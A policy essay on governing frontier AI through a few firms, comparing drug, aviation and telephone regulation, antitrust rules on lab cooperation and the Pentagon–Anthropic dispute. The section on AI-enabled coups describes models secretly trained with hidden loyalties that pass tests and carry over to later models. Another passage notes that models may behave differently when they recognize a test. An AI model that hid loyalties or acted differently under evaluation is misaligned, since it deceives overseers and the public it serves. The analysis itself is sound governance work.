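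In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete. Each time, the company had to submit more, and the 60-day review period started again. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States, where the company had given out tablets only for supposed trials.

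In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to show with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA actively approved it. The old law, passed in 1938, had protected Americans from thalidomide mainly because one reviewer was stubborn. OpenAI's 2026 plan for AI has the same weakness as the 1938 law, because a developer could release a model if government testers missed their deadline.

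The new standard had clear benefits. When the FDA applied the standard to drugs it had allowed between 1938 and 1962, it found that more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products did not work as their makers claimed. Patients had been paying for these drugs, and sometimes taking them instead of better ones.

### What happens when companies pay for reviews?

By the early 1990s, FDA drug reviews often took more than two years. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying fees, and in return the FDA committed to faster decisions. Fees covered 7% of the drug review program's costs in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). In fiscal 2025 they covered about 77%, as the program spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from public funds, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee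 Amendments FY 2025*.

The money paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The program's total budget was nearly 18 times the $100 million a year that the June 2026 House draft would give CAISI.

A company can't buy a favorable decision with its fee. The FDA pools the fees and can spend them only if public funding for reviews stays above a legal minimum, which was about $288 million in 2025. According to preliminary FDA figures, about a quarter of priority applications and a third of standard ones filed in fiscal 2024 were not approved in the first round.

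The industry's influence is more indirect. Every five years the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies, and Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged. The current goals are to review 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six, according to Friends of Cancer Research. Patients and academics can comment, but they don't have an equal role in the negotiations. The Congressional Research Service says critics worry that dependence on fees could affect the impartiality of the FDA's scientists.

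The current fee program expires in September 2027. *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), from the biotechnology industry group BIO, reports that the next version would keep the existing review timelines and add outside assessments of what determines first-round decisions. Public money isn't guaranteed, and fees give the FDA some protection from political budget cuts. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) reported that the Trump administration had eliminated about 3,500 FDA positions, nearly a fifth of the agency's workforce.

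### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

Reviews became faster under the fee system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the typical approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1% for those approved in the eight years before the law took effect to 3.5% in the eight years after. These numbers are too small to show that faster reviews made drugs more dangerous.

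*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines may have done more harm than the fees, by rushing reviewers through the hardest decisions.

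Faster approval also gets useful drugs to patients sooner. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee system had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. This suggests that paying for more reviewers was worthwhile overall. It doesn't show that every deadline was worthwhile, since more public money could also have paid for reviewers.

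The approval rules seem to have favored large companies. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half. Critics replied that the number had started to fall before the law, and that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though not by as much. L. G. Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that the rules had badly damaged research productivity at smaller American firms, while the largest firms gained more from weaker competition than they lost.

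The fees are a small part of this burden. In fiscal 2025 the FDA charged $4.3 million for an application that needed clinical data, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. That is less than half a percent of the roughly $1 billion or more that researchers estimate a new drug costs to develop, including failures. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The trials cost far more, and waiving them would defeat the purpose of the law. For small AI developers too, the cost of the evidence a regulator demands may matter much more than any fee.

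### The telephone monopoly

After Alexander Graham Bell's original patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of new companies entered the American telephone industry, and by 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones. AT&T, which had grown out of Bell's patents, bought many of its rivals and refused to connect most of the others to its long-distance lines.

In December 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury promised the government in a letter that the company would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without official approval. The Kingsbury Commitment was as voluntary in form as the AI companies' accord of 2026, but the government had backed its demands with a credible threat. The commitment didn't restore competition. Most towns ended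 up with only one telephone company, and in 1921 Congress made it easier for AT&T to buy others.

The government gained a lot by dealing mainly with one company. AT&T ran a reliable national network with common technical standards, and it used long-distance revenue to keep local bills low. The share of households with a telephone rose from 35% in 1920 to 93% in 1980, though rising incomes also helped. AT&T could afford long-term research, and its Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947.

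But the regulator often knew little about the company. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over federal telephone regulation in 1934, did not open a full formal investigation of AT&T's interstate rates until 1965. Before that, it mostly relied on informal talks. Dealing with a single company made such talks easy, but it left the FCC with no competitor whose costs or service it could compare with AT&T's.

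### What AT&T kept off the network

AT&T's terms of service, which the FCC enforced, banned customers from attaching other companies' devices to its telephones. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear a call. AT&T objected that it made voices harder to understand, and in 1955 the FCC sided with the company. A federal court overturned the decision the next year, noting that callers could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

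A more important case involved the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone network. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset in the device's cradle, so the two were not electrically connected. The FCC ruled in 1968 that AT&T could not ban the Carterfone or other devices that did not harm the network.

AT&T then required customers to put its own protective equipment between the network and other companies' devices. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with a technical standard, and any registered device that met it could plug into an ordinary jack. This opened the market to cheap answering machines, fax machines and modems.

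AT&T's safety argument had some basis, because a badly designed device could send dangerous voltages down the line. The problem was that AT&T got to decide what was dangerous when it had sales to lose. A similar conflict of interest could arise in AI if leading laboratories helped decide whether competitors' open-weight models were safe enough to publish.

AT&T kept some inventions inside the company. Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman had built a working answering machine by 1934. The historian Mark Clark found that AT&T's managers held back the technology, partly because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. The FCC could hardly object, because it did not know the machine existed.

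A 1956 settlement forced AT&T to license its existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that other companies' inventions building on those patents rose by 17% over the next five years. The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry, where AT&T still controlled most of the market. This is good evidence that the monopoly held back innovation in its own industry.

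The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984, 70 years after Kingsbury's letter. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to less than 60% within a decade.

### Comparing the three industries

| | Aviation | Medicines | Telephones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Two main makers of large airliners | Hundreds | One dominant company until 1984 |
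| Agreed tests | Detailed design standards and failure estimates | Controlled trials | None for outside devices until the 1970s |
| Who pays for oversight | Mostly taxes, but manufacturers pay the staff who do delegated work | Companies, for about 77% of drug review costs | Taxpayers |
| Independence | Weak in the MAX case | Government staff decide, but industry negotiates the deadlines | Weak, since the FCC relied heavily on AT&T's information |
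| Effect on entry | Makes it costlier, though development costs probably matter more | Makes it costlier, especially for small firms | Kept competitors out for decades |

Having fewer firms to regulate did not reliably produce better oversight. The FDA, with hundreds of companies to regulate, has been better at demanding proof than the FCC was with one. A test that companies can't easily redefine and agency staff who can refuse approval seem to matter more. The telephone market opened up after the FCC adopted a technical test, and the 737 MAX failure happened where the FAA left a critical judgment to Boeing. Three well-known cases can't prove that these two factors matter more, and the industries differ in many other ways.

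### Would an aviation regulator work for AI?

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modeling AI oversight on agencies like the FAA. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were right while the dangers were unclear, but that AI now resembles cars, airplanes and drugs, valuable products that can kill many people if companies design them badly.

Under his plan, models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, with protections against political favoritism. Developers would also have to secure their model weights and promptly report safety incidents. The testers could work for a government agency or private organizations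 that the government authorizes and inspects.

This avoids the worst feature of the MAX case, because a laboratory's own employees would not decide whether its model passed. Amodei also anticipates that a company could follow every rule and still build something dangerous. He warns that if lawmakers set a fixed list of requirements too early, companies may spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. The MAX case supports his concern. But flexible rules depend more on the regulator's judgment, so the regulator needs experts who can argue with the laboratories as equals.

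AI differs from aircraft in ways that make the plan harder to carry out. The biggest is that AI has no settled tests. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a dangerous failure, the rule of thumb for aircraft shows only that it probably fails dangerously less than 0.3% of the time. At a million similar requests a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 dangerous failures daily. Aircraft engineers make up for the limits of testing by calculating how parts fail, but nobody can yet do the same for a model's billions of weights.

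Drug approval may be a better guide, since the FDA often approves medicines whose workings scientists don't fully understand, as long as controlled trials show that they help. But AI models, unlike drugs, face attackers who search for the rare requests that defeat their safeguards. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

AI also changes much faster. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, that length will grow more than fourfold during a standard ten-month FDA review. Amodei worries that the seven to eight years a drug typically spends in the regulatory pipeline is too long for medicines that AI helps discover. An AI regulator would probably have to decide within weeks, and it should be able to extend that deadline for the hardest cases.

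A regulator would also have to decide which updates to an AI model need a new review. The MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737, and the FAA is still working out how to handle new technology in old designs. AI developers would have an even stronger reason to present a major change as a minor update if doing so saved them months of testing.

Finally, people can copy a model. Regulators could ground every MAX within days because they knew where the planes were and airlines obeyed. A laboratory can withdraw a model from its own servers even faster, but nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of computers. This makes approval before release more important for AI than for aircraft, and Amodei's security requirements essential. It also means that American approval would do little about an equally capable model that a Chinese company published.

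Approval before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during a company's own tests, such as the 2026 break-ins. In aviation, a manufacturer needs a special certificate even to fly a prototype. A similar permit for the riskiest AI experiments could require the company to show that it had cut off internet access.

The aviation industry learned much of what it knows by investigating crashes. That would be a terrible way to learn about biological weapons or losing control of AI, where the first disaster could kill far more people than any plane crash. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and may need stricter rules.

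For smaller accidents and near misses, though, governments could copy the National Transportation Safety Board now. An AI accident board would need only the legal power to get records, question staff and publish its findings, even without a settled test for safe models. It could have investigated the break-ins by several laboratories' models and looked for shared causes, instead of leaving each company to explain its own accident.

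## Can competition law be squared with safety rules that rely on few firms?

Competition authorities generally want more companies in a market, because rivals push each other to cut prices and improve products, but the few-actors argument is stronger when there are fewer companies. Competition law and safety can also conflict when companies cooperate. If three laboratories agree to hold back a dangerous kind of model until they have better safeguards, they may be acting responsibly, but they are also competitors agreeing not to sell a product.

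Competition law probably allows much of the cooperation that safety needs, such as warning other companies about an attack. An agreement among companies to slow AI development is much riskier, and may be illegal in the United States unless a government orders or supervises it.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A few kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

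Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se. A court might see an agreement to pause as a limit on output, because the laboratories would be promising not to develop or release products for a while.

A pause might fail under the rule of reason too. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition is too dangerous.

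Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. That is uncertain, but laboratories can also argue more narrowly that buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so a common safety test would help them compare products. The 1978 decision allows courts to consider this kind of benefit to competition, though it is a much better defense for a shared test than for a pause.

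Even a good defense may not reassure a company's lawyers. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and state governments can sue even if federal officials see no violation. Suppose a lawyer sees a 5% chance that a court will rule that an agreement to delay was illegal and that it caused customers $2 billion in losses. The expected damages, once tripled, are 5% of $6 billion, or $300 million, while most of the benefit from the delay goes to the public.

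### Is Europe more open to safety arguments?

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph allows exceptions. To qualify for one, the companies have to prove that their agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market.

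In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement between companies that made most of Europe's washing machines. The companies had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. Customers could no longer buy some cheap machines, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient ones.

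The Commission reached the opposite conclusion about German carmakers in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group all had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and had agreed not to compete by cleaning beyond that requirement. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardizing the opening of the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid.

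Both agreements limited what customers could buy, but the washing machine makers agreed to exceed the legal requirements, while the carmakers agreed not to. A joint promise to run stricter safety tests is more like the washing machine agreement. A joint slowdown is harder to defend, because it would also delay useful products, and the laboratories would have to show that no milder measure would work. An exemption from American law wouldn't protect a company from European fines, which can reach 10% of its worldwide turnover.

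### Four kinds of cooperation

| Cooperation | Example | Legal risk in the United States | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Warning rivals about accounts that are copying models | Low | Including prices, customers or product plans |
| Common tests | Agreeing on how to measure hacking skills | Low to medium | Designing a test that only incumbents can pass |
| Joint release conditions | Agreeing not to sell a model until it passes | High | Punishing companies that refuse |
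| Agreed slowdown | Agreeing to train no larger models for six months | Highest | Binding promises without government involvement |

Firms already share some threat data through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it at all.

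Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that laboratories could catch more dangers by testing each other's models, since each laboratory has its own blind spots. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025. Felstead also proposes that laboratories share reports of accidents and near misses, and pool computing power for safety work, which could help smaller laboratories.

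Shared safety tests carry more antitrust risk when companies use them to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential American safety code. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and they won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to grant antitrust immunity to the company that organized the recruitment. A test that no open-weight model could pass might similarly protect the laboratories that sell closed models, whether or not it made anyone safer.

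Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and competitors then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself and greatest if they sign a formal agreement. An intermediate option is for each to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when to pause. But this could still look like coordination, because one company's failure would stop another's work. The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

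### The exemption bill

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would exempt cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers theft or misuse of AI by hostile states, help with dangerous weapons, serious damage to infrastructure, loss of control, unauthorized access, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such risks.

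Companies could share information about AI security risks and help each other reduce them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, provided they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their plan would probably increase AI security risks overall.

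The bill is stricter about sharing information than about agreed delays. It bars companies from using the information-sharing provision for price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market, but that clause doesn't mention delays. Companies wouldn't need the department's approval for a delay, which could last indefinitely, and their notice would be secret. Customers can't easily challenge an agreement they don't know about, so the department would often be the only check.

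An earlier version, proposed by Representative Bob Latta in June, was narrower in some ways. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the July bill explicitly protects the agreement itself. Latta's version also required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other main federal antitrust agency, and allowed the FTC to go to court.

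Schiff and Banks first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill. They submitted a text similar to Latta's on July 13, and it was "ordered to lie on the table", which left it available for later consideration (Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later they introduced the separate bill, S. 5105 (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The exemption doesn't appear to have become law.

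### Is an exemption necessary?

Schnabel and Crane argue for the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They say that researchers who find a danger in several companies' models need to call their counterparts quickly, but in-house lawyers can't approve this because the law is too unclear. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and companies that ask either agency for advice often wait months.

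Distillation is Schnabel and Crane's best example of a problem that companies can't solve alone. If three companies have similar models and only two limit sales to trusted customers, a Chinese developer can copy the third company's model. Schnabel and Crane also suggest that companies could agree to give the government more than the 30 days of early access in President Trump's June order, since a company that did so alone might lose ground to competitors.

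Schnabel and Crane compare the bill with a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. Federal agencies had announced in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't prevent such sharing, but companies still hesitated, partly because the announcement didn't protect them from private lawsuits. The comparison is convincing for threat data but weaker for agreed delays, because an agreement to hold back products restricts competition much more directly. Schnabel and Crane are also not neutral, because they developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

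Other lawyers think existing law is enough. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, America's largest business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about coordinated limits on AI. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

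In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on cooperation between competitors, according to ProMarket, so new guidance may be coming. It could quickly make companies more comfortable sharing threat data and running common tests, though it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Law360 reported that the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). It also reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust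 Shield*).

The companies have something to gain from an agreed slowdown. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, a six-month slowdown that cut that spending by 10% would save it about $2 billion. If its competitors slowed down too, it might not lose any customers. A company can be sincerely worried about its models and also want to spend less, but the financial motive is a good reason to attach conditions. An expiry date, a public summary, outside checks, and a ban on discussing prices or spending would make the slowdown much less useful as a cover for collusion.

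### Why AI may stay concentrated anyway

Even without agreements between companies, the economics of AI may favor a small number of them. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) identify large economies of scale, which arise because developers need expensive computing power, data and talent to build a model but can then sell it to any number of customers.

Suppose each AI company spends $1 billion a year on training and $10 a year to serve each customer, and there are 100 million customers. One company that served everybody would spend $20 per customer. Ten companies with 10 million customers each would each spend $110 per customer. If they competed so hard that the price fell close to $10, none of them could recover its training costs, and some would eventually have to leave the market or merge.

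A market can also tip, meaning a small lead grows until one company dominates. More customers bring more revenue and more data about what people want, which can help a company build a better model and attract still more customers.

But competition was fierce when Korinek and Vipra published their paper in November 2024. In a little over a year, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. xAI had reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. In direct comparisons, people preferred the top model to the second-placed company's best model only about 55% of the time. According to many observers, prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

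The race between Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 suggests that the market still hasn't tipped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* makes the same argument and warns against early intervention. But the leaders can compete fiercely, including on price, while the rising cost of training leaves very few other companies able to enter.

Korinek and Vipra are also concerned about vertical integration. A company that owns data centers, trains models and sells office software can operate more cheaply, but it can also charge rival laboratories more for computing power or make its own model the default in its software. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Korinek and Vipra wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to new companies and stop a monopoly in models from spreading to the products that use them. Regulators would separately set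 standards for safety, privacy and reliability. This combination fits the few-actors argument well, because the government could regulate whichever companies lead without encouraging concentration.

FTC staff examined links between stages of the AI supply chain in a January 2025 report on partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received a share of the laboratories' equity or revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for others to get computing power and engineers and for laboratories to switch providers, and could give cloud companies sensitive information about AI developers. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

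That last concern complicates the proposal to have cloud providers check what laboratories report about their training. The checks would give Google, for example, even more information about Anthropic, which is both its customer and its competitor. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by letting providers send the records from these checks only to a regulator and banning commercial use of them.

### Do more competitors mean more danger?

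*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams that can work faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, partly because a team that knows it is behind may gamble to catch up. Laboratories should therefore be more willing to share warnings about threats than news of their progress, an approach that competition law also favors.

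A simpler model shows how the number of competitors matters. Suppose several equally good laboratories are racing for one prize, and a laboratory that skips safety tests works twice as fast as each of the others. Skipping the tests also creates some chance of a disaster that makes winning worthless. The table shows how large a risk a laboratory would accept if it cared only about the prize and expected the others to run the tests.

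| Number of laboratories | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of finishing first if it skips tests | Skipping pays if the risk of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | Never pays |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 45% |

In this model, most of the danger comes from adding a second laboratory. Going from three laboratories to ten raises the acceptable risk by 12 percentage points, about half as much as going from one to two. The model therefore supports having a single laboratory more strongly than it supports keeping three instead of ten. It leaves out penalties, reputation and conscience, all of which could make a laboratory more careful.

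Supervision costs are a weaker reason to want few developers. If the regulator assigned 20 engineers to each developer, supervising 12 developers instead of six would cost about $120 million more a year. That is little money for this industry, though the regulator might struggle to find 120 more qualified engineers.

On the other hand, a company without close competitors may become too important to punish. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering money. It paid $1.9 billion, but American prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial. A few months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks were difficult to prosecute because they were so large that charging them might hurt the economy. A government might be equally reluctant to suspend the only model that its hospitals and army can use.

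A regulator can suspend a laboratory more easily when its customers can switch to another. With three laboratories of similar quality, suspending one leaves customers two alternatives. The American government kept export controls on Anthropic's newest models for 18 days in 2026, which would have been much harder if nobody else had sold a comparable product. Going from one strong laboratory to three therefore adds a lot of enforcement power, while going from three to ten probably adds much less. If safety rules are weak, though, more competitors could still worsen the race between laboratories.

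### Arrangements that could serve both aims

The simplest solution is a limit set by government. If a law required every developer to stop when its model reached a certain danger level, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but doesn't expect Congress to act soon. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law generally doesn't forbid it. A law requiring 60 days of government testing would also treat every laboratory equally without any agreement between them.

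States may also be able to authorize safety cooperation that federal antitrust law would otherwise forbid, as *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues. Under Supreme Court decisions that go back to 1943, the state must adopt a clear policy of replacing competition and must actively supervise the companies. A North Carolina dental board, run mostly by dentists, had stopped non-dentists from whitening teeth. In 2015 the court ruled against the board because the state had not supervised it closely enough. A state that authorized a slowdown would therefore need officials who understood AI well enough to reject the companies' plans.

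The federal government has a similar tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protects the participants from antitrust claims. The attorney general first has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and officials oversee the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is unclear whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify. Still, requiring approval in advance is a much stronger safeguard than the notice in the Schiff-Banks bill.

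Governments could also make it easier to enter the market while keeping safety rules strict. They could require the largest cloud companies to rent computing power to qualified developers on equal terms, and require anyone who trains a frontier model to accept audits and protect the model's weights. A new laboratory would then have a fairer chance against one with its own data centers, but couldn't compete by skipping safety tests.

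If governments open up access to computing before they can enforce the safety duties, they may get a faster race with more developers to watch. They could first open access for training models well behind the frontier, where extra competition lowers prices and adds less danger, and extend it to frontier training once regulators have the staff to inspect new developers.

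## Does governing through a few firms concentrate too much power?

Whoever controls a few leading laboratories may gain power that nobody else can check. Even without regulatory capture or high prices, an executive or a president might command a vast number of AI systems that carry out any order. Governing through a few firms could make both outcomes more likely, because it gives the state a reason to keep the number of laboratories small and a means of directing them.

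### How a small group could use AI to take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power normally takes many people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that they all keep quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%.

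A leader could concentrate power by replacing people with AI that is loyal to him alone. For example, a head of state could have military drones and government software obey him personally, perhaps in the name of efficiency. Once AI does enough of the work, soldiers and civil servants can no longer stop him by refusing orders.

Secret loyalties are harder to notice. An executive or a few engineers could train a model to advance their interests while it appears to serve everyone. The model would pass its tests, and the army would install it. Laboratories increasingly use their models to build new ones, so a hidden loyalty could also carry over to later models. With few developers, many institutions could end up using the same compromised model.

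Exclusive access to a model can concentrate power even if the model has no hidden instructions. If a laboratory's internal model is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or designing weapons, the few people who can use it without limits could gradually gain influence until nobody could resist them. Some safety measures add to this risk. Keeping a dangerous model from the public protects people from criminals, but it leaves the laboratory, and perhaps its government, with an ability that others lack. Two companies and a few governments already know about weaknesses in widely used cryptography that nobody else can examine. They appear to be using this knowledge responsibly, but outsiders mostly have to trust them.

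The full argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials. Anthropic told the US Department of Defense in early 2026 that its models were not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Exclusive access is probably the nearest of these dangers, because a hacking model can help a small group long before any model can run an army.

### How a safety power could serve other ends

A government could gain similar power through laws that seem reasonable. Suppose a law lets officials inspect models, order changes and block releases. Each company then depends on the officials' goodwill. An official could ask for something unrelated, such as data about certain users, and mention that the review of the company's next model is taking longer than expected. If the company gives in, there is no order for anyone to challenge in court.

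Most safety tools can also be used to abuse power. Software that finds people asking how to grow a pathogen could also find people planning a protest. Officials who choose which organizations get early access to a powerful model could reward their friends. If they can suspend dangerous models, they could suspend one because its developer criticized them. With three leading laboratories, they could affect most users of the best models by pressuring only a few executives.

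### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used purchasing laws rather than any AI safety law to try to force a laboratory to change its terms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

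American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

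On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

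Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

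Hegseth had invoked two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no authority to order the contractors' boycott. The evidence included an email from Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the label. He wrote to Anthropic the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin blocked the boycott and the government-wide ban but left the department free to choose another supplier.

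In September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about Hegseth's use of the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. It held, two to one, that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

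Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

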